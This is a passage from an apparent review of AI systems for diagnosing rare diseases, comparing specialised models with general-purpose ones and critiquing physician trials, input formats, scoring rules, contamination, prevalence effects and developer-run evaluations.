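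A lead of 1.87 months is also small compared with the average of 46 months these patients had waited from their first symptoms to a recorded suspicion. On average, 40 of those months passed before they reached either hospital. RaDaR might save more time if doctors used it earlier, as the team suggests, but the records would then contain less information. It also saves no time unless a doctor picks the right disease from the list and acts on it.

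### Other comparisons with physicians

Four other studies compared physicians with a system, and three of them also measured how well the physicians did with the system's help. The figures for RareLens are the share of rare-disease patients flagged at a first visit. The other figures show how often the first diagnosis was right.

| System | Physicians | Without the system | With the system | System alone |
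|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRare, an agentic system | 5 specialists | 54.6% | Not tested | 64.4% |
| RareSeek-R1, a rare-disease model, with its knowledge graph | 3 junior | 37.6% | 54.5% | 58.2% |
| | 3 mid-level | 47.9% | 59.7% | 58.2% |
| | 3 senior | 57.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model | 27 mid-level | 42.2% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| | 15 senior | 58.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
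| RareLens, which combines several models | 23 | 36.9% | 56.9% | 78.4% |

The DeepRare study included the most experienced physicians, each with at least ten years of practice in rare diseases. They could use search engines and reference works but no AI tools. When only the first answer counted, DeepRare diagnosed about 16 more of the 163 cases correctly than the physicians. When up to five answers counted, it scored 78.5% and the physicians 65.6%.

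However, DeepRare and the physicians received only HPO terms, so the physicians lacked details they normally rely on. Zhao and colleagues also dropped 37 of the original 200 cases because the physicians thought they contained too little information, which probably left easier cases than the hospital usually sees. The researchers call DeepRare the first program to beat experts at this task, but Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Mao and colleagues whose title makes a similar claim for PhenoBrain, one of DeepRare's tools.

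In the RareSeek-R1 study, nine physicians read the full records of 110 patients with 12 neurological and metabolic diseases, without reference materials. RareSeek-R1 by itself was right in 47.3% of cases, about the same as the mid-level physicians. Adding its knowledge graph raised that to 58.2%, about the same as the senior physicians. Two weeks later, the physicians read the same records again with the model's reasoning. In one case, a physician corrected a diagnosis from Angelman syndrome to Prader-Willi syndrome after seeing the patient's rapid weight gain and poor muscle tone noted in that reasoning.

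All three groups improved, and the junior physicians improved most. But Yang and colleagues had no comparison group that reread the records without the model, so part of the gain may come from rereading them. In RaDaR's trial, physicians with only internet access more than doubled their accuracy on the second attempt. The internet probably explains much of that gain, but the result shows why a before-and-after comparison can overstate a model's contribution.

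### A general-purpose model in orthopaedics

The study with the largest gains used a general-purpose model. For *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues wrote one short case for each of 40 rare diseases that orthopaedic doctors may encounter, such as osteogenesis imperfecta, which makes bones brittle. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each diagnosed 36 of the 40 correctly, and DeepSeek-V3.2 diagnosed 27. The team then showed 42 physicians Claude's main diagnosis, five alternatives and a brief explanation for each case. Every physician's accuracy rose, by 17.5 to 35 percentage points.

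These scores are weak evidence about performance on ultra-rare diseases. All 40 diseases come from a Chinese national list limited to diseases with a clear diagnostic procedure and an available treatment, so they are likely to be among the better-known ones. The cases were tidy summaries based on a disease registry, and similar descriptions may have been in the models' training data. The physicians could not look anything up and had no scans, which orthopaedic diagnosis normally depends on. They also repeated the cases on the same day, so they probably remembered them.

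In 1,680 pairs of answers, no physician changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. This offers limited reassurance, because Claude's main diagnosis was wrong in only four cases. Most physicians had already misdiagnosed those four, so there were few correct answers that Claude could have led them to change. Li and colleagues did not record confidence, so they could not have detected the problem that appeared in RaDaR's trial.

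### Correct suggestions that physicians did not take

Most physicians who used a system still did worse than the system alone. The clearest exception was the senior physicians using RareSeek-R1, who scored nearly nine points higher than the model alone, presumably because they could recognise some of its mistakes.

In the orthopaedic results, physicians kept a wrong answer at least 269 times when Claude's main diagnosis was right. They were wrong at first in 872 of the 1,680 answers, and corrected 435 of these after seeing Claude's output. Of the 437 that stayed wrong, at most 168 could have concerned the four cases that Claude got wrong. The marking was strict, so some of the wrong answers may have been close, such as "dystonia" for a particular inherited form of it.

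*RareLens* describes the same problem on a larger scale. Its test used 371 patients with rare diseases and 916 without. One physician assessed each case alone, and another could view the system's output. Only cases answered correctly in the first stage moved to the second, where the right disease had to be among the first five answers. Of all the rare-disease patients, RareLens passed both stages for 52.3%, physicians who could view its output for 32.4% and physicians alone for 7.0%.

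Most of the physicians' failures without RareLens therefore began when they did not suspect a rare disease. With its help, they flagged more of the patients with rare diseases without raising more false alarms. The developers also report that this help corrected 49.8% of wrong screening decisions and reversed 7.3% of right ones. Different physicians made the decisions with and without help on each case, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between doctors as well as the effect of RareLens.

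Over the full path, which added a follow-up diagnosis, treatment and prognosis, RareLens succeeded for 21.3% of rare-disease patients. Physicians with help succeeded for 10.0%, and those without help for 0.8%, or three patients. The test was strict because a mistake at any stage counted as a failure at that stage and every later one.

The developers suggest that physicians may distrust advice that conflicts with their own view, or stick to their first idea. The physicians had to form an impression before they could see the output, which may have encouraged this. *RareLens* cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI were, on average, less accurate than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

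Physicians can thus reject correct suggestions and become too sure of wrong ones. Telling them to trust the system more would reduce the first error but could worsen the second. They need a way to tell which suggestions to trust, such as evidence they can check.

### No trial against a frontier model

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have randomised physicians between a specialised rare-disease model and a current frontier model. The existing results cannot show which helps physicians more, because the studies used different patients, physicians and baselines. Claude raised orthopaedic physicians' accuracy by about 25 points compared with working from memory alone, while physicians using RaDaR scored 21 points higher than a group using only internet search.

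A trial to settle the question would probably have to be much larger than RaDaR's. Chen and colleagues calculated that they needed 35 physicians per group to detect a difference of 16 points. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a difference of 5 points would take

35 × (16/5)² ≈ 358

physicians per group, if their scores varied as much. Five points is a realistic figure, because RaDaR led the general-purpose gpt-oss-120b by 4.8 points on records from the hospital that supplied the trial's cases.

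### Reanalysing unsolved cases in Boston

The most direct evidence of benefit to patients comes from a study of a general-purpose model. In the study, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI used o3 Deep Research to reanalyse the data of 376 people whose cases remained unsolved after earlier genetic analysis. According to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), the reanalysis led to 18 confirmed diagnoses, or 4.8% of the cases.

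An old case can become solvable without a new test. If a hospital had sequenced Mira's exome before anyone linked her gene to blindness, the result would have been inconclusive. Once researchers published the link, the hospital could find the answer in the same data, but only if someone looked again. Alan Beggs, who directs the rare-disease research centre at Boston Children's, says in OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026) that the team had 10 to 15 years of such cases and had not had time to revisit them all.

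The work on each case went through four stages:

1. **Prepare the data.** The researchers removed identifying details and assembled the patient's HPO terms, age and gender, sometimes with a doctor's notes. They added a table of genetic variants, already filtered to remove common ones. It gave each variant's rarity, likely effect and known links to disease, and usually showed whether the parents had it too.
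2. **Ask for explanations.** The model searched the literature and proposed genes and variants that might explain the symptoms, with its evidence. Beggs says it usually named between two and six, and that sometimes none was right.
3. **Review the candidates.** At least two members of the team assessed each one by the standard rules that laboratories use to classify variants.
4. **Confirm the diagnosis.** A finding counted only after a certified laboratory had confirmed the variant and the clinical team had told the family.

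The team first tried the method on solved cases. The model analysed each case twice. It found the right gene and variant both times for 48 of 51 patients with various rare diseases, and the right diagnosis both times for 45 of 57 with neuromuscular diseases. For another 15 patients, it named the right gene every time but found both faulty copies of the gene in only 12. The team used these cases to improve its instructions to the model, so the scores may be higher than on new cases.

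In these solved cases, the lower of the model's two confidence scores averaged 85.6 when it was right both times and 42.1 when it was wrong or gave no answer. The reviewers used the scores to decide which candidates to focus on in the unsolved cases.

| Group of unsolved patients | Yield | Confirmed diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | 13.3% | 2 of 15 |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10.0% | 10 of 100 |
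| Neuromuscular disease | 6.6% | 4 of 61 |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 1.0% | 2 of 200 |
| All groups | 4.8% | 18 of 376 |

The yield depends partly on how likely each condition is to have a single genetic cause. The result for early psychosis is very uncertain, because two diagnoses in 15 cases are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 40%.

One of the neuromuscular patients, Kyra, first showed muscle weakness at age nine. The team linked it to a variant in the gene *HSPB8* and diagnosed a form of myofibrillar myopathy, a muscle disease, shortly before she turned 28. In an early-psychosis case, the model connected a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 with the child's heart, immune and psychiatric symptoms, and inferred that a piece of the chromosome was missing there. The table did not list this deletion, but further sequencing confirmed it.

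People outside the research team had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but these were missing from the team's records. That leaves 11 new diagnoses, or 2.9% of the cases. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as harmful or probably harmful, so a simpler program that rechecked old data against updated databases might have found some of those too.

The study did not compare the model with such a program, with Exomiser or with specialists reanalysing the cases without the model. OpenAI notes that other reanalyses of heavily reviewed cases also solve less than 10% of them. The 18 diagnoses show that the model produced useful leads, but not that it produced more of them than an established method would have.

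The researchers also did not measure false leads, the specialists' effort, the cost or any changes in patients' care. Beggs's figure of two to six candidates per case implies roughly 750 to 2,250 candidates in total, or about 40 to 125 for every confirmed diagnosis. The model took six to ten minutes per case, not counting the time people spent reviewing its output, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026). The reviewers also knew the model's confidence, which could have influenced their judgement.

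OpenAI had a stake in the result. Its staff helped design and carry out the study of its own model, and much of the public information about the work comes from the company. The OpenAI Foundation is paying for the next stage, which the Boston centre will lead. OpenAI's involvement is unlikely to have influenced the diagnoses themselves, because they were confirmed in the laboratory, but it gives outsiders more reason to want a comparison with other methods.

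Independent comment on the study is scarce. ABC News quotes Catherine Brownstein, who worked on the study, and Kyra, who called the model useful but urged caution. Viñas spoke to Spichak about doctors' trust in AI generally. OpenAI says the study is not evidence that anyone should use its models to diagnose disease.

o3 Deep Research had no extra training on rare diseases, but specialists supplied carefully filtered data, wrote the instructions and checked every answer. The researchers did not test GPT-Rosalind, a specialised OpenAI model for the life sciences, on these cases.

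### A narrow algorithm in Ontario

ThinkRare, an algorithm at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario, scans electronic health records for children who may need to see a rare-disease specialist. It uses criteria that experts chose and does not predict which disease a child has. It has led to 21 new diagnoses, with what Spichak describes as a 70% success rate. If that is the share of tested children who received a diagnosis, about 30 children were tested.

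One patient, a boy called Antony, learned at age ten that he had Chung-Jansen syndrome, an ultra-rare genetic disease. Tests then found the same condition in his mother and brothers. The diagnosis gave the family access to school support they could not get before.

ThinkRare flags only a few of the several hundred thousand children who visit the hospital's clinics, so its success rate does not measure how many it misses. Its project manager acknowledges that the records may be poorer for children who are not white or who live in rural areas. The current version cannot use doctors' free-text notes, but the team plans to add language models that can read them.

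## Why the studies disagree

DeepRare, the agentic system, came first when its developers, Zhao and colleagues, tested it. When RaDaR's developers, Chen and colleagues, tested it on records from three Chinese hospitals, it trailed RaDaR by 21 to 35 percentage points. Both results may well be right, because the teams gave the systems different material. In their main tests, Zhao and colleagues gave every system a list of HPO terms, whereas Chen and colleagues let RaDaR read the whole record.

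The table shows Recall@5 at the three hospitals, including a test in which RaDaR also received only HPO terms. DeepRare's scores are calculated from the gaps that Chen and colleagues report.

| Hospital | Patients | RaDaR, full record | RaDaR, HPO terms only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 211 | 66.92% | 35.07% | 32.23% |
| Xuanwu | 35 | 72.57% | 28.57% | 37.14% |
| Xijing | 27 | 84.07% | 55.56% | 62.96% |

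With only HPO terms, RaDaR listed the right disease for 99 of the 273 patients, and DeepRare listed it for 98. With the full record, RaDaR listed it for about 189. The gap between the systems therefore seems to come almost entirely from the input.

RaDaR's rare-disease training explains little of the disagreement. Given the full Peking Union records, the general-purpose DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepRare by about 30 points without rare-disease training or tools, and RaDaR scored only five points higher than DeepSeek-R1.

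The rerun of DeepRare was also incomplete. One of its phenotype rankers, PubCaseFinder, was offline in May 2026, and Chen and colleagues had access to only about three quarters of DeepRare's case bank. DeepRare's design allows the central model to use the original text as well as the terms, so information missing from the terms may not explain the whole gap. But the case search and phenotype rankers use only the terms, so a poor list of terms weakens the evidence they give the central model.

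### What a list of terms leaves out

In an example from Zhao and colleagues' supplement, a patient's record described recurrent hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) after birth, with convulsions. DeepRare's extraction step reduced this to "hypoglycemia; seizures". Omitting "recurrent" removed a diagnostic clue, because low blood sugar is common in newborns and usually passes, but repeated episodes point to a much smaller group of hormonal and metabolic diseases. The HPO has a term for recurrent hypoglycaemia, so the error came from the extraction step, not the vocabulary.

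Another of their cases shows how a missing test result can lead to a wrong diagnosis. A newborn had high ammonia, brain swelling and poor muscle tone. DeepRare's first answer was ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, and none of its five answers was the correct one, carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1 deficiency. A urine test for orotic acid often distinguishes the two diseases, but the input did not include one.

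Some clues have no HPO term. Yang and colleagues give the example of sildenafil, a drug that doctors often prescribe for high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. When RareSeek-R1 made a correct diagnosis, a median of 23.1% of the features in its written reasoning had no HPO equivalent. Most of these were imaging findings, procedures or tests of organ function.

On 4,306 records from its training hospitals, RareSeek-R1's Recall@1 fell from 68.4% with the full text to 19.2% with HPO terms. A language model translated the Chinese records into English before another program extracted the terms, so either step could have introduced errors.

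Exomiser scored 5.7% on the automatically extracted terms and 23.2% on RareBench's curated ones. These scores come from different patients, but Yang and colleagues also tested cleaner terms on the same records by keeping only the findings that match the HPO profile of the patient's confirmed disease. The table gives Recall@5.

| Matching findings in the record | Patients | Exomiser, all terms | Exomiser, matching terms | RareSeek-R1, matching terms | RareSeek-R1, full record |
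|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 2,368 | 14.5% | 12.7% | 40.1% | 78.7% |
| 2 to 4 | 1,675 | 13.4% | 36.9% | 72.1% | 81.9% |
| 5 or more | 263 | 13.4% | 42.7% | 73.4% | 84.0% |

For patients with at least two matching findings, removing the irrelevant terms roughly tripled Exomiser's score and brought RareSeek-R1 within about ten points of its full-text score. But the researchers needed to know the diagnosis to identify the irrelevant terms, so no hospital could do the same for an undiagnosed patient. In more than half of the records, the program had extracted at most one matching finding, so Exomiser had very little relevant information to use.

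The full record may also give a model too much help. A doctor who prescribes sildenafil for a patient's lungs probably already suspects the disease, and some records contained genetic results. Chen and colleagues cut each record off before the first mention of the diagnosis, but earlier tests and treatments could still reveal what the doctors suspected. Full-text scores may therefore overstate how well a model would do at a first visit. The bias runs the other way for phenotype rankers tested on automatically extracted terms, which score lower than they would with a specialist's list.

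### Published cases

Published cases can inflate a system's score if they were in the model's training data or if the system can look up a close match during the test. Giving GPT-4o similar cases from DeepRare's case bank raised its correct diagnoses from one to 25 of the 40 published cases in MME. The bank draws on the same public collections as the tests, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it contains cases very similar to those in MME.

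How much it helps to find earlier patients depends on how often diseases recur. DeepRare led the next-best system by 27 to 30 points on MME, MyGene2 and RAMEDIS, where many patients share a disease. RAMEDIS, for example, has 624 cases but only 74 diseases. On DDD, which has 2,283 cases and 2,150 diseases, the lead was under four points. The collections differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that DeepRare's average lead depends heavily on finding earlier patients with the same disease.

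Training on published reports seems to help less than looking up a match. RareSeek-R1 was trained on many such reports, and the description of its training texts mentions no check for the reports that the test cases came from. The training texts may therefore include reports on patients in the Phenopacket Store. Even so, RareSeek-R1 diagnosed only 21.0% of the Phenopacket Store patients from HPO terms without its knowledge graph.

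Chen and colleagues tried to limit contamination by using reworded case reports and private hospital records. The private records are the better safeguard, because rewording a case report makes the passage harder to recognise but keeps the unusual combination of findings.

### Records from the training hospitals

Testing on private records can still give an advantage to a model trained on other records from the same hospitals. This applies to RareSeek-R1's main test set, which also covers only 75 diseases.

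RareSeek-R1 ranked the right disease first in 47.5% of these cases when it saw only the chief complaint, normally a sentence or so about why the patient came. It scored less than half that on HPO terms extracted from the entire record. Yang and colleagues conclude that the chief complaint is one of the most important parts of a record, but one sentence is very little evidence for choosing among 75 diseases. The model may have learned which diseases these hospitals see and how their doctors describe them, or the sentence may often contain a hint of a diagnosis that someone had already suggested. Testing a general-purpose model on the same sentences would help distinguish between these explanations.

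RareSeek-R1 scored slightly higher on records from other Tianjin hospitals than on records from the hospitals that supplied its training data, so testing a model elsewhere does not necessarily lower its score. But its lead over other models was largest at the hospitals that supplied the training data, which is a clearer sign that it had an advantage there.

### Outdated comparators

Language models improve in the time it takes to publish a study of them. When DeepRare's results appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, the newest model in the comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was a year old, and GPT-5 had since come out.

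MeDxAgent added less to newer models than to older ones, and other systems built around a model may also add less as the model improves. DeepRare's average lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet may therefore be larger than its lead over a current frontier model.

DeepRare's old central model may also have put it further behind RaDaR. Chen and colleagues followed the original configuration, so in May 2026 DeepRare was still using DeepSeek-V3, which dates from December 2024.

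### How the answers are scored

Most of these studies use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the recorded diagnosis. This seems to work reasonably well when the rules are clear. Chen and colleagues measured GPT-4o's agreement with two clinicians on RareArena using kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.95 and 0.97 for first answers and 0.83 and 0.87 for lists of five. Kappa between the two clinicians was 0.89.

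The rules themselves differ much more, especially for answers that are broader or narrower than the recorded diagnosis.

| Test | Broader answer | More specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, RareArena | Accepted if the category contains fewer than 10 disorders | Rejected |
| Chen and colleagues, hospital records | Rejected | Rejected |
| Chen and colleagues, physician trial | Accepted if closely related | Accepted |
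| Yang and colleagues, main analysis | Rejected | Rejected |
| Yang and colleagues, secondary analysis | Accepted if it is a parent category | Rejected |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o decides | GPT-4o decides |

For a patient with mixed cryoglobulinaemia type II, for instance, Yang and colleagues count the answer "cryoglobulinaemic vasculitis" as wrong in their main analysis but correct in their secondary one.

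Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the position of the correct diagnosis in the list, but gave it no rule for broader categories. Some of their recorded diagnoses also include several diseases. For one patient with optic nerve damage, the recorded diagnosis lists five conditions, including a form of glaucoma, so GPT-4o could have accepted any of them.

Exomiser scored 35.5% in Reese and colleagues' study but 27.0% in Yang and colleagues', although both tested it without DNA data on 5,213 patients with 378 diseases from the Phenopacket Store. Scoring may explain some of the difference, because Reese and colleagues accepted broader diagnoses. They also included findings that doctors had ruled out, which may have contributed.

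Which system performs best can also depend on how many of each system's answers a study counts. On RareBench, Chen and colleagues found that the phenotype ranker LIRICAL had the highest Recall@1 of the systems they tested, but RaDaR and gpt-oss-120b beat it on Recall@5. Averaging by disease instead of by patient can change a result just as much.

### Tests without ordinary patients

Most of these test sets contain only patients with rare diseases, so a system loses nothing by naming a rare disease every time.

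Suppose system A names a rare disease for every patient and is right for 60% of those who have one. System B is right for only 50% of them, but correctly names no rare disease for 98% of the other patients. A would score ten points higher on a test that included only rare-disease patients. But among 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have a rare disease, A would make 60 correct rare diagnoses and diagnose a rare disease in 9,900 people who do not have one. B would make 50 correct rare diagnoses and wrongly diagnose a rare disease in only 198 of those people, so most doctors would prefer B.

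The most useful measure here is positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who really have a rare disease. It depends on three numbers: prevalence, the share of tested patients with a rare disease; sensitivity, the share of those patients whom the system flags; and specificity, the share of other patients whom it correctly leaves unflagged. The formula is

prevalence × sensitivity / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

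RareLens's screening model has a sensitivity of about 78% and a specificity of 93.5%. If 1% of patients have a rare disease, its positive predictive value is

0.01 × 0.78 / (0.01 × 0.78 + 0.99 × 0.065) = 0.0078 / 0.07215 ≈ 11%

About eight of every nine flagged patients would therefore not have a rare disease. Specificity would have to rise to about 99.2% for half of the flagged patients to have one.

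The screening classifier that Zhao and colleagues added to DeepRare has the same problem. In their test, 20% of all patients and 84% of flagged patients had a rare disease. If the prevalence were 1% and the error rates stayed the same, about 17% of flagged patients would have one.

If 1% of patients have a rare disease, a test at real prevalence would need 20,000 patients to include 200 with one, and researchers would have to be reasonably sure that the other 19,800 had none. It is easier to test a mixed group and recalculate the result for the expected prevalence, as above. This works only if the patients without rare diseases resemble those a doctor sees, including people whose common illnesses look like rare ones.

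### Who ran the tests

In the main comparisons below, language models with rare-disease training or added tools won only when their own developers ran the test. This could happen without dishonesty, because developers know how to get the best results from their own system, and they choose the test cases and the competitors. The same concern applies to DeepRare's poor result, because a competing team ran it with parts missing.

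Results that go against a team's own interest deserve more weight. Zhan and colleagues reported that GPT-5 beat their own system, TrustMed-RL, and Chen and colleagues reported that LIRICAL beat theirs, RaDaR. Scores count only a system's first answer unless the table gives another measure, and they can be compared only within a row.

| Tested by | Input | Winner | Comparator | Result | Did the winner's builders run the test? |
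|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | HPO terms, seven public test sets | DeepRare | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 57.2% to 33.4% | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Peking Union records | RaDaR | DeepRare | 66.9% to 32.2%, first five | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Peking Union records | RaDaR | gpt-oss-120b | 66.9% to 62.1%, first five | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | HPO terms, RareBench | LIRICAL | RaDaR and other systems | Highest Recall@1 | No |
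| Yang and colleagues | Records from other Tianjin hospitals | RareSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | 71.9% to 57.8% | Yes |
| RareLens's developers | First-visit histories | RareLens | GPT-5 | 65.5% to 57.1% | Yes |
| Reese and colleagues | Findings from published cases | Exomiser | o1-preview | 35.5% to 23.6% | Yes, in part |
| The Glasgow team | HPO terms, ultra-rare diseases (fewer than 1 in 100,000) | The team's own ranker | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 25.6% to 22.4%, not a clear lead | Yes |
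| Zhan and colleagues | Simulated consultations | GPT-5 | TrustMed-RL | 54.2% to 37.1% | No |
| Eiz AlDin and colleagues | HPO terms from Boston hospital notes | Llama 3.3 70B | OpenBioLLM-70B | 20.3% to 9.5% | No |
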